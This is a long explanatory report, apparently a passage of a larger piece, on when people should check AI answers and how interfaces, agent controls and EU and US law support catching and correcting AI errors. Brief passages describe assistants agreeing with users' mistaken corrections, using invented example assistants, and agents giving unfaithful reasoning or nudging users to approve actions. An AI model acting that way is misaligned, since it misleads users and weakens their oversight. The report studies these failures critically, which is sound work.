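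chance of error × chance that checking finds it × loss avoided > verification cost

Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, checking would find 60% of errors, and catching one would save the user $50. The expected benefit of checking is:

0.1 × 0.6 × $50 = $3

If the user's time is worth $30 an hour, a two-minute check costs $1 and is worth doing, but a ten-minute check costs $5 and isn't. The break-even point is six minutes. The table shows how the break-even point changes when one of the numbers changes.

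| Change | Expected benefit | Longest check worth doing |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | 6 minutes |
| The AI is wrong only 2% of the time | $0.60 | About 1 minute |
| Checking finds 90% of errors | $4.50 | 9 minutes |
| Catching an error saves $1,000 | $60.00 | 2 hours |

As an AI becomes more accurate, checks have to be quicker to be worth the user's time. A link to the relevant clause could cut a ten-minute check to two minutes. A reliable confidence figure can help the user choose which answers to check, though it doesn't make checking faster.

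The rule leaves out the risk that a check will lead the user to reject a right answer. If that happened to 5% of right answers and cost $20 each time, the expected loss would be 0.9 × 0.05 × $20, or $0.90. The benefit would fall to $2.10, enough to justify a check of about four minutes. Users also have to guess most of these numbers. For example, the patient may not realize how large the bill could be.

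Someone who follows the rule will sometimes skip a check and accept a wrong answer. Most experiments would count that as overreliance. Fok and Weld think they would be mistaken to do so, and would instead judge reliance by whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right, given what was known beforehand. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, relying on the AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

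### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If people skip checks to save effort, a designer can try to make them think before they accept an answer. Researchers call designs that do this cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them:

- People made their own decision first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds.
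- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

For each photo of a meal, the 199 participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it misidentified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a quarter of the photos. The table shows the results for picking the ingredient, with the three forcing designs combined.

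| | No AI | Explained suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all photos | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow the AI's mistakes, but people without any AI still did much better on the photos the AI got wrong. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay or a button.

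Nor did the forcing designs significantly improve accuracy overall. The percentages in the table imply roughly the following for 100 photos:

| | Shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 75 photos the AI got right | 54 | 50 |
| Right answers on the 25 photos the AI got wrong | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 56 | 57 |

People gained about five right answers and lost about four. The losses would outweigh the gains with an AI that was right more than about 80% of the time, unless the errors people caught were more serious than the ones they introduced. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 100 answers also adds up to 50 minutes, which costs $25 at $30 an hour.

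Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

The benefits were also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much participants enjoyed demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers, including the replacement, from 2% to 11% among those who enjoyed such work most. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, a rise that was not statistically significant.

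Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also had people answer first, to measure reliance. If answering first makes people more careful, those experiments may underestimate overreliance in everyday products, where people see the AI's answer right away.

The patient with the bad knee could only guess at the number of sessions. Someone who knows a subject well gains more from deciding first, because they can compare the AI's answer with a considered one of their own. They should probably not share their answer until the AI has replied, because models often agree with a user's opinion.

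### Evidence for and against

Another approach is for the AI to present evidence for and against each possible answer, without recommending one, and let the person weigh it. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed this in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). In the usual approach, sometimes called "recommend and defend", the AI picks an answer and then justifies it.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool for diagnosing skin cancer. The doctor chooses a possible diagnosis, and the tool shows which features of the image count for or against it. A doctor who suspects melanoma can then look at the evidence against it before settling on that diagnosis. If the tool gave only a single recommendation, the doctor might see only reasons to agree.

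Tests of the approach have had mixed results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that people made more accurate decisions when they saw evidence for and against than when they got a recommendation or only an explanation. People who saw the evidence also relied less on the AI, but they rejected correct advice slightly more often than people who got a recommendation.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports no significant improvement. Participants saw evidence only if they asked for it, and they made little use of it. The approach may therefore have the same problem as source links, which most people don't open.

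A later experiment, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), compared the two approaches by having 290 people in the UK judge whether a text contained a given theme. They performed about equally well with either approach, but there was a bias that their scores didn't show.

The researchers looked for bias by separately measuring two things that an accuracy score combines. Sensitivity is how well people distinguish texts that contain the theme from texts that don't. The decision criterion is how readily they answer "yes" overall. A warning that makes people reject more AI answers of every kind changes only their criterion.

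Weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting a recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) recommends the approach for experts, such as doctors and lawyers, who have time to explore the options and are accountable for serious decisions. Miller himself accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions at scale. Someone who wants to know how many physiotherapy sessions their plan covers probably doesn't want arguments for several different numbers.

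### Feedback on past decisions

People may also get better at spotting errors if they find out afterwards whether the AI was right. In a reanalysis of 74 papers, Berger, Burton and colleagues found that people did better with explained AI advice in experiments that gave such feedback (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, posted December 2025, revised August 2026).

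The revised version also looks at feedback in general, with or without explanations. Compared with the better of people or AI alone, people working with AI had a Hedges' *g* of 0.12 in experiments with feedback and −0.17 in those without, though the evidence for a difference was tentative. When the AI gave explanations, the difference between experiments with and without feedback was larger, at 0.60, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.94.

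People can learn from feedback alone how often the AI is wrong, but if they also see explanations, they can learn what its wrong answers tend to look like. For example, a factory worker might discover that when the heat map marks a reflection, the alarm is usually false.

Berger and colleagues adjusted for 12 other differences between the experiments, one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. The evidence is still only correlational, and feedback didn't make explanations useful in Marusich and colleagues' experiment.

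Most experiments also give people little time to learn, typically a single session of 30 questions with no practice. Berger and colleagues had detailed enough data from three experiments to see whether people changed over time. Participants learned to follow an AI that outperformed them, but only when they had useful information to learn from.

Outside experiments, staff who use the same tool every day could get quick feedback by practicing on old cases with known answers. This would take work time and help only if the AI still made the same kinds of errors. Staff who practiced on an older model's errors could learn to look for mistakes that the new one no longer makes.

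### The best support depends on the task

Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis' review, 7 found that a design change made reliance more appropriate, 5 found that it made reliance less appropriate, and 6 found no explicit effect. Differences between tasks may explain some of this variation.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of support on visual puzzles, in which people work out which shape completes a pattern, and on logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

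Without AI, 100 students solved 24.6% of the puzzles; with it, they solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or the AI's probability for each option made no significant difference over showing the AI's answer alone. In another study, 27 students got 49.8% right after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, but their confidence rose.

Another 80 students answered the logic questions. The table shows how often they accepted a right answer from the AI and how often they replaced a wrong one with the right answer.

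| What came with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation written by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the AI's own explanations did significantly better than every other group, and better than the AI itself, which scored 60%. They accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, but still left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

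The verification argument could explain part of this. A logic question contains everything needed to judge an explanation, so a reader can compare each step with the text. Kim and colleagues' factual questions often didn't include the facts needed to check an explanation. For a visual puzzle, the reader has to match a written description to shapes, which can be difficult.

But the experts' explanations were also text about the same questions, and they helped much less. The two tasks also differed in the AI model used, not only in format. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers and explanations for the logic questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, wrote the explanations for the puzzles. Each group had only 20 students, all with backgrounds in science or technical subjects. Cohen and colleagues caution that their experiments can't isolate the reason for the difference.

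The researchers also tried dividing the puzzles between the students and the AI, using a simple rule that accepted the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities were far apart and kept the student's answer otherwise. This would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% when students saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers worked this out afterwards from the same students' answers, so it needs a fresh test. It would probably work less well on the logic questions, where the AI often gave wrong answers very high probabilities.

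### Evidence compared with explanations

An AI feature can also show people the evidence and let them use it to judge the answer. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested this with non-experts who judged whether claims were true and whether an AI's verdicts on them were right. The researchers varied the type of explanation, how certain the AI was and whether it was correct. Participants could easily open the underlying evidence at any time.

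Participants relied on the evidence to check the AI in every version of the experiment. They opened it less often when they also had a written explanation, but still turned to it when the explanation seemed flawed or incomplete.

Opening the evidence only when an explanation looks wrong is a sensible way to save time if wrong explanations are easy to spot. It fails when an explanation is wrong but convincing, as some were in Kim and colleagues' experiment, because the reader sees no reason to check.

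Participants in the fact-checking experiment opened evidence far more readily than search engine users do. The participants' only task was to check claims, and the evidence was easy to reach. Sun (2026), whose PhD thesis includes the experiment, concludes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that no single form of explanation is enough for every task.

The researchers had deliberately removed the sources' names, but participants still tried to guess how reliable the sources were. A product can show the names. If the insurer's name appeared above the quoted clause, the patient could quickly see that the evidence comes from the wrong plan.

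## What lets people correct an AI's output?

A patient who sees the old insurer's name above the clause knows that the answer is wrong, but the screen still shows 20 sessions. Correcting the answer and keeping it correct takes several steps.

| Step | What the patient has to do | What a feature can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | Suspect that 20 is wrong | Highlighted passages, a signal that support is weak |
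| Locate it | Find out that the problem is the plan | A link from each claim to its source, a list of the context used |
| Change it | Put in the new plan | Direct editing, accepting only part of an output |
| Confirm the change | Check that the new answer uses the new plan | A comparison of versions, undo |
| Keep it from returning | Make sure next month's answer uses it too | Correcting stored information, reusing the correction, reporting, human review |

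A thumbs-down button helps with almost none of this. The developer learns that a user disliked an answer, often without learning why, and the answer stays as it was. If enough people press the button, a later version might make fewer mistakes of that kind. But a developer can't tell from a thumbs-down that the patient changed jobs in March, so the patient's stored plan would still be out of date. Reporting an error to a person who can change the outcome is more useful, and Oregon's policy requires that option for higher-risk uses.

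### Errors that editors miss

Omissions are especially hard to notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the other seven were places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the systems that caught the most errors may also have flagged many correct passages.

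People can also miss errors when they edit an AI's output. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) looked at beginners revising AI-written audio descriptions, which tell blind people what a video shows. Most editors left some subtle errors in place, and mistakes about where things were in the scene were harder to spot. The draft's wording also influenced what editors wrote, and some editors added details that the video didn't show.

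One draft mentioned chili sauce because the software had given the model the video's YouTube description. The editing screen didn't show that description, so an editor who wondered about the sauce couldn't see where it came from. Showing the inputs can therefore help people trace an error as well as notice it.

### Changing one part of an answer

If the patient asks the assistant to fix a number, it may rewrite the whole answer and drop a condition that was correct. Letting the patient edit the number directly avoids this. If the assistant rewrites the text, a comparison that marks every change lets the patient accept the new number, restore the dropped condition and undo anything else.

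Editing piece by piece may not fix a problem with the whole text. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compared AI-written and human-written abstracts of scientific papers. The AI-written ones were better structured but less coherent overall. Editing sessions averaged 300 edits, yet the differences remained.

The amount of editing is also a poor measure of how carefully someone checked. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), participants who didn't know whether a person or an AI had written an abstract made edits that were about 63 characters smaller on average when it was the AI's. The AI's abstracts may have needed less work, or their fluent style may have hidden their problems.

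### SCILIRE: checking data cell by cell

*Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes SCILIRE, a system built at the Australian research agency CSIRO that supports all five steps. SCILIRE reads scientific papers and fills in a table whose columns the researcher has chosen. Researchers start with batches of up to ten papers and correct the results. Once they are satisfied, usually after 50 to 100 papers, they let SCILIRE process the rest.

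One of its first users was collecting reports of which insects attack which plants. Suppose, as an invented example, that a paper describes aphids damaging potatoes and mentions that the neighboring field contained barley. SCILIRE enters "aphid" in the insect column and "barley" in the plant column. The researcher could correct it like this:

1. **Notice.** SCILIRE compares each cell with the paper's text and shows how closely they match. "Barley" matches perfectly because the word is in the paper, so the signal doesn't reveal this error. The researcher has to read the evidence.
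2. **Locate.** SCILIRE shows the three paragraphs that best support the entry, with the matching words in bold. One of them makes clear that the barley was next door.
3. **Change.** The researcher types "potato" in the cell. SCILIRE extracts the text of each paper in two ways, so it may also have an alternative record to compare.
4. **Confirm.** The new value appears in the table, and the cell turns yellow to show that a person has reviewed and corrected it. The researcher can then lock the data.
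5. **Keep it from returning.** SCILIRE saves the corrected record. When it reads another paper, it searches the corrected papers for the most similar one and gives the model a record from it as an example.

The model doesn't have to retain anything for the last step, because the software puts the example in the prompt each time. However, a mistaken correction could also become an example and spread the mistake.

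To test how much the examples help, Bölücü and colleagues had GPT-5 extract data that people had already compiled by hand in 18 datasets. They used records from those datasets in place of a user's corrections. They scored the output with a strict version of F1, from 0 to 100, that counted a cell as correct only if it exactly matched the hand-compiled dataset.

Only ten of the datasets were large enough to test with 100 corrected papers. Averaging the published scores for those ten gives:

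| Corrected papers to choose an example from | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 19.7 |
| 10 | 28.4 |
| 100 | 28.4 |

Bölücü and colleagues conclude that about 100 papers generally work best, but on these ten datasets the first ten papers provided all of the average gain. The scores were still low enough that a researcher would have to check the results.

The researchers also followed four groups of scientists who used SCILIRE for their own work. The table compares the first round of corrections, when SCILIRE had no examples, with the last.

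| Field | Values edited | Minutes per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 30% → 20% | 6 → 7 |
| Environmental studies | 35% → 3% | 13 → 3 |
| Biochemistry | 7% → 5% | 11 → 3 |
| Medical manufacturing | 12% → 25% | 6 → 9 |

Bölücü and colleagues write that edits and time both fell in three of the four cases, but their figures show both falling in only two. In agriculture, the scientist edited less but took a minute longer per paper.

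Fewer edits can mean that the AI made fewer errors, or that people checked less carefully as they got used to it. The accuracy of the finished datasets would help to separate these explanations, but Bölücü and colleagues don't report it. They do report that users opened the supporting evidence or the paper before most decisions to accept or reject a record. That is far more checking than most studies of source links have found, perhaps because these scientists needed the data for their own research.

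Checking everything can still take too long. The agriculture project has more than 6,000 papers to process. At seven minutes each, that would take more than 700 hours, or over four months of full-time work. SCILIRE therefore lets users export later batches unchecked. Users who do this could first check a random sample to estimate how many errors remain.

### How doctors edit AI drafts

Many hospitals now offer doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Clinicians often ignore them, although the figures vary widely.

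| Study | Drafts used |
|---|---|
| *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York | 19.4% |
| *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), 1,570 messages | 8.4% |
| *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 919 messages in Dutch | 58% |

Even in the Dutch study, only about 25% of all replies kept more than a tenth of the draft's text. In one example, a patient with norovirus asked about a stool test. The draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms, but the clinician changed this to four weeks after the virus and explained what further tests might follow.

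Editing AI drafts doesn't reliably save time. In New York, the system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no reply, which gave staff more to read. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies in which doctors with AI drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on an analysis of 146,000 conversations suggesting that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply from scratch.

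Doctors may not notice the lost time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their workload.

Clinicians seem to screen out many bad drafts. An automated checker in the guardrails study found 0.27 errors per draft in those clinicians used, compared with 0.69 in those they discarded. But some omissions were more common in the drafts they used. For example, failing to tell a patient to seek more urgent care was 1.1 percentage points more common, though clinicians used only 132 drafts, so the difference amounts to one or two drafts. Clinicians may also have fixed some of these errors before replying, since the checker examined only the drafts.

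AI scribes listen to an appointment and draft notes, which the doctor can edit before signing. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for errors. Medical Economics (2026) reports that 94.7% of notes had no serious errors and that physicians signed nearly 15% without any edits. In one note, the scribe wrote that a patient had diabetes when she didn't.

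If those rates applied to all the notes, and errors were equally common in the notes that nobody edited, the number signed with a serious error untouched would be:

7,545 × 5.3% × 15% = about 60

The true number could be much lower, because physicians who found an error would usually edit the note. It could also be higher, because the physicians may have missed errors when they rated the notes.

Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety* that people and software copy, summarize and reuse signed notes, so a false diagnosis could spread to other parts of the patient's record. Correcting the original note would leave those copies unchanged. Similarly, deleting a saved memory does not delete the chat it came from.

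In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians often either edited the drafts heavily or used the AI only for the sections they considered more reliable. They reported correcting errors and restoring missing details.

These figures don't show whether messages or notes that began as AI drafts ended up with fewer errors than ones the doctor would have written alone, or whether patients were better off.

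### People use an AI more when they can adjust it

The option to correct an AI can affect people's decisions even if their corrections aren't very good. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this with a statistical model that predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a math test. Participants knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they earned more money for more accurate predictions.

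In the first experiment, 288 people chose between relying on the model and making their own predictions. When they couldn't change the model's predictions, 32% chose it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

The second experiment, with 816 people, tested how much control they needed.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
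| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Almost as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust its predictions by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 10, even though a 2-percentile adjustment does little to correct a prediction that is off by 17.5. People who could adjust the model also made smaller errors on average, because more of them used it and it was more accurate than their own judgment.

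In the third experiment, 818 people made one round of predictions, learned how well they had done, and chose a method for a second round.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Own predictions | 24.5 |
| Model, with any adjustment | 20.3 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |

Small adjustments made no significant difference to accuracy compared with leaving the model alone, and unlimited adjustments seem to have reduced accuracy. People chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in skill. But the researchers offered some people limited adjustment and others unlimited adjustment, at random, and those offered the limited option did better.

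In the first round, when the researchers assigned the methods, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied than those who couldn't. Their satisfaction was about the same whether or not their adjustments were limited. An edit button could therefore make people like a product more and use it more often without helping them catch any errors.

Limiting corrections makes sense only when the AI has at least as much relevant information as the user. In these experiments, the model and the participants had the same nine facts about each student. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments can improve accuracy when people have important information that the model lacks. The patient knows which plan they have now, so an assistant that let them change the answer only from 20 sessions to 21 would be useless.

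### Does the assistant keep a correction?

When a user edits a table, the software saves the change. A correction typed into a chat is more text for the model to read, and the model may not follow it. The model may also stop applying a correct correction later, or accept a mistaken one. For example, if a patient misremembers a limit as 30 and objects to the assistant's answer, the assistant might apologize and agree, even if the clause stating the limit is in the text it was given.

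Earlier studies found both problems in related situations. ChatGPT didn't reliably follow a preference Joshi had saved, Quan and colleagues' AI companion failed to retain some corrections, and hints led the models in Young's tests to wrong answers.

Young put the hints in the question, though, rather than objecting to an answer the model had already given. A model might be less likely to change an answer it has already given, or more likely to change it because the user seems annoyed. These studies therefore can't show how often an assistant accepts a mistaken correction in an ordinary chat, or for how many turns it keeps following a correct one.

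A test needs to measure both problems together, because fixing one can worsen the other. Suppose users object to 100 answers, and 70 of the objections are right and 30 are wrong. The behavior of the three assistants below is invented.

| Assistant | Right corrections accepted | Mistaken corrections accepted | Right answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 30 |
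| Always agrees | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 70 |
| Checks the source first | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 87 |

A company that counted only how often an assistant accepts valid corrections would prefer one that always agrees. Users might prefer it too, because it never argues. Researchers would then have to ask related questions several turns later to check whether the valid corrections had lasted.

Designers can also rely less on the model to retain corrections. A product could list the current corrections beside the chat, where the patient could see "New health plan since March" and remove it if it is wrong. Software could then add the list to every prompt, much as SCILIRE does with its examples. The model could still fail to use an item, but the prompt would at least contain the right information.

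### When the AI acts on the user's behalf

An AI agent might answer the question about physiotherapy and also book the sessions. Editing its answer afterwards doesn't cancel the bookings, so the user needs controls before, during and after the action.

A preview shows what the agent is about to do, and an approval request makes it wait for permission. An action log shows what the agent did, and undo reverses it. How much each helps depends largely on whether the action is reversible.

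| Action | Can the patient undo it? | Useful control |
|---|---|---|
| Add the sessions to a calendar | Yes | A log with an undo button |
| Book 20 sessions | Only until the clinic's cancellation deadline | A preview with the dates and the deadline |
| Pay a deposit | Only if the clinic gives refunds | Approval that shows the amount and the refund rules |
| Email medical records to the old insurer | No, once someone has read them | Approval that shows the recipient and attachments |

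An undo button for the email would be misleading if it only deleted the patient's copy. A short delay before sending would give the patient time to cancel it.

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems and identifies six design patterns that regulators could require.

| Pattern | What the user gets | What can go wrong |
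|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A step-by-step record, live or afterwards | The stated reasoning may be unfaithful, or too long to follow |
| Control transfer | A way to pause the agent or take over | An action may be half finished |
| Watch mode | On sensitive sites, the agent needs supervision and records less | The user may not pay attention |
| Custom rules | A choice of which actions need approval | The rules may be vague, or the agent may nudge the user to approve |
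| Editable memory | A way to inspect and change what the agent has stored | The company may bury it in the settings |
| Sandbox status | A display of whether the agent is confined to an isolated environment, and whether the confinement is working | A poor measure may give false reassurance |

Stopping an agent can mean several things. If the patient presses pause after the agent has booked 12 of the 20 sessions, it could keep those bookings and make no more, finish the remaining bookings or cancel the 12. Feng and colleagues raise this as a design problem but don't propose a general answer. A useful pause screen would list the 12 bookings and let the patient choose one of these options.

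Feng and colleagues recommend that regulators start with the patterns companies have the least reason to adopt. Many companies already show an agent's reasoning because users find it helpful, but few show whether the sandbox is working. They also call for tests of how such requirements affect users, in case they backfire. Their study analyzed interfaces and collected no data on users, so it can't show whether any of the six patterns prevents mistakes.

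### Approving without reading

An approval request protects users only if they read it. Feng and colleagues warn that requiring someone to watch an agent doesn't guarantee attention. They compare this to Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, though they may still be inattentive.

The figures on doctors' notes suggest the same risk, but they can't show how often people approve things unread, because a physician may read a note carefully, find nothing wrong and sign it without edits. An agent's approval requests are also shorter than clinical notes and should be easier to read, but there may be many more of them.

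Suppose an agent takes 40 actions a day, of which 1% are wrong and 4 can't be undone. If it asks about every action and the user spends 30 seconds on each request, this takes 20 minutes a day. The user will see a wrong action only about every two and a half days, so they will probably learn to click "approve" without checking. If the agent asks only about the 4 irreversible actions, this takes two minutes a day. The user can review the other 36 in the log and undo any mistakes, though they may not open the log.

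The wording of a request also matters. "Allow the assistant to contact your insurer?" gives the patient little to check. If the request instead reads "Send your surgery report to" followed by the old insurer's name, the patient can see the error in the request itself.

Researchers could test this by planting mistakes, as Litvak did in scientific papers. An agent would occasionally ask people to approve something harmless but wrong, such as a booking at the wrong clinic in a simulated system. The researchers would vary how often it asks and what the request shows, and count how many wrong requests people approve to see whether they catch errors. To find out whether people end up better off, the researchers would also have to measure how many correct requests people refuse, how much time people spend and how much harm irreversible mistakes do.

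## Which disclosures and corrections does the law require?

A company that makes a chat assistant can usually decide whether to show sources, stored memories or a preview of an action. It has less choice when its AI helps make decisions about someone's health, credit or job, because several laws then require some kind of disclosure.

The law's requirements depend mainly on who is owed the information. When a bank uses AI to assess loan applications, for example, the loan officer needs to know when to overrule the AI, while an applicant who is refused needs to know why and how to challenge the decision.

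### EU rules for professionals who use AI

The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI, and many of its duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices is also included. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider, and the organization that uses it, such as a bank, the deployer.

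*Article 12*, on the European Commission's website, requires the system to record events automatically for as long as it is in use. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article uses the term "traceability" for this but doesn't require a link from each claim to its source. A bank could comply with logs that only its engineers can read, and Article 12 gives neither the loan officer nor the applicant a right to see them.

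The article specifies the required contents of logs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough, because many serious failures come from how people and AI work together. For example, a log might show that a loan officer approved a recommendation at 9:14 but not whether they looked at the evidence first.

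Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use, which must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known risks and how to interpret its output. Much like a model card, these instructions describe the system in general, so the loan officer can't learn from them whether a particular recommendation is wrong.

*Article 14*, also on the European Commission's site, covers human oversight. The provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples are invented.

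| What overseers must be able to do | Example at the bank |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice when it malfunctions | Know that it has seen few self-employed applicants |
| Remain aware that people tend to overrely on AI | Take training that includes wrong recommendations |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 70 doesn't mean a 70% chance of repayment |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Approve a loan that the system advised against |
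| Intervene or stop the system | Switch it off after a data error |

The Act uses the term "automation bias" for the tendency in the second row, but doesn't specify how a provider should keep people aware of it. A permanent on-screen warning might be enough, although warnings on every answer can make people reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. For remote biometric identification, it also requires at least two competent people to each verify a match before the deployer acts on it. The law can waive this verification for police and border control where it would be disproportionate.

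### When do the EU duties start?

Guides to the AI Act written before July 2026 will mostly give the wrong dates. On July 24, 2026, the *Official Journal of the European Union* published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force three days later. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists the old and new dates:

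| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The bank therefore has until December 2027 to comply with the rules on logs, instructions and oversight.

An assistant that answers questions about an insurance plan probably isn't high-risk, so these articles wouldn't require it to link to the physiotherapy clause. Even an AI system that refuses claims may fall outside these articles. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for health insurance, and public authorities' decisions about healthcare benefits, but it doesn't list claims handling by private insurers.

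### The US test for clinical software

The United States has a rule that depends directly on whether a professional can check an AI's recommendation. Software that helps doctors make decisions may count as a medical device, which can require clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software that meets four criteria:

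1. It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as X-rays or continuous glucose readings.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

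A developer whose software fails the test hasn't broken the law, but it may face more regulation. The test therefore gives developers an incentive to show evidence.

The agency explains how it applies the test in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on January 29, 2026, to replace a version from earlier that month. The guidance isn't binding, and developers can meet the fourth criterion in other ways. The FDA recommends that the software or its labeling describe, in plain language:

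- what the software is for, and for which patients
- what information it needs and why
- how its developers built and tested it, including what data they used
- what is known and unknown about the individual patient, such as missing test results

One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatment options for kidney failure. The doctor sees which guideline the software used, how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria for each option, and whether anything was missing from the medical record. For software that warns of drug interactions, the FDA says developers should link directly to a trusted, up-to-date source, such as DailyMed, a database of drug labels.

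The FDA also warns against overloading the doctor with information. It recommends putting what matters most to the decision first and making further detail available. That fits the evidence on the effort of verification, since a 40-page validation report would contain the basis for a recommendation but take too long to check.

Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to regulate certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, but it does regulate software that predicts whether they will occur in the next 24 hours. In the 2022 version of the guidance, urgency counted against software under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says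 that moving urgency to the fourth criterion doesn't change the overall approach, and that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

Software that fails one of the other criteria counts as a device even if it comes with an explanation. The heat maps that helped radiologists avoid false alarms, for example, came from software that analyzes X-rays, so that software would be a device. Software that makes medical recommendations to patients is also a device, even if it shows the same evidence that a doctor would see. The FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some of this software.

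Another federal rule, from 2024, requires developers of certified medical records software to let users see details about the predictive tools they supply with it, such as the data used to train them. In December 2025 the government proposed removing these requirements, so they may no longer apply.

### European rights to see and correct personal data

Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people affected by a decision the right to ask an organization for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. They can also have mistakes in that data corrected, which the GDPR calls rectification.

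These rights don't depend on whether a system is high-risk, so they also cover ordinary chat assistants. If the patient with the bad knee lives in the EU, they can require the company to correct a stored memory that names the wrong health plan. It's less clear what should happen to the November chat, because it accurately records what the patient said at the time. The GDPR doesn't require the assistant to show that it used the old plan next to its answer about physiotherapy.

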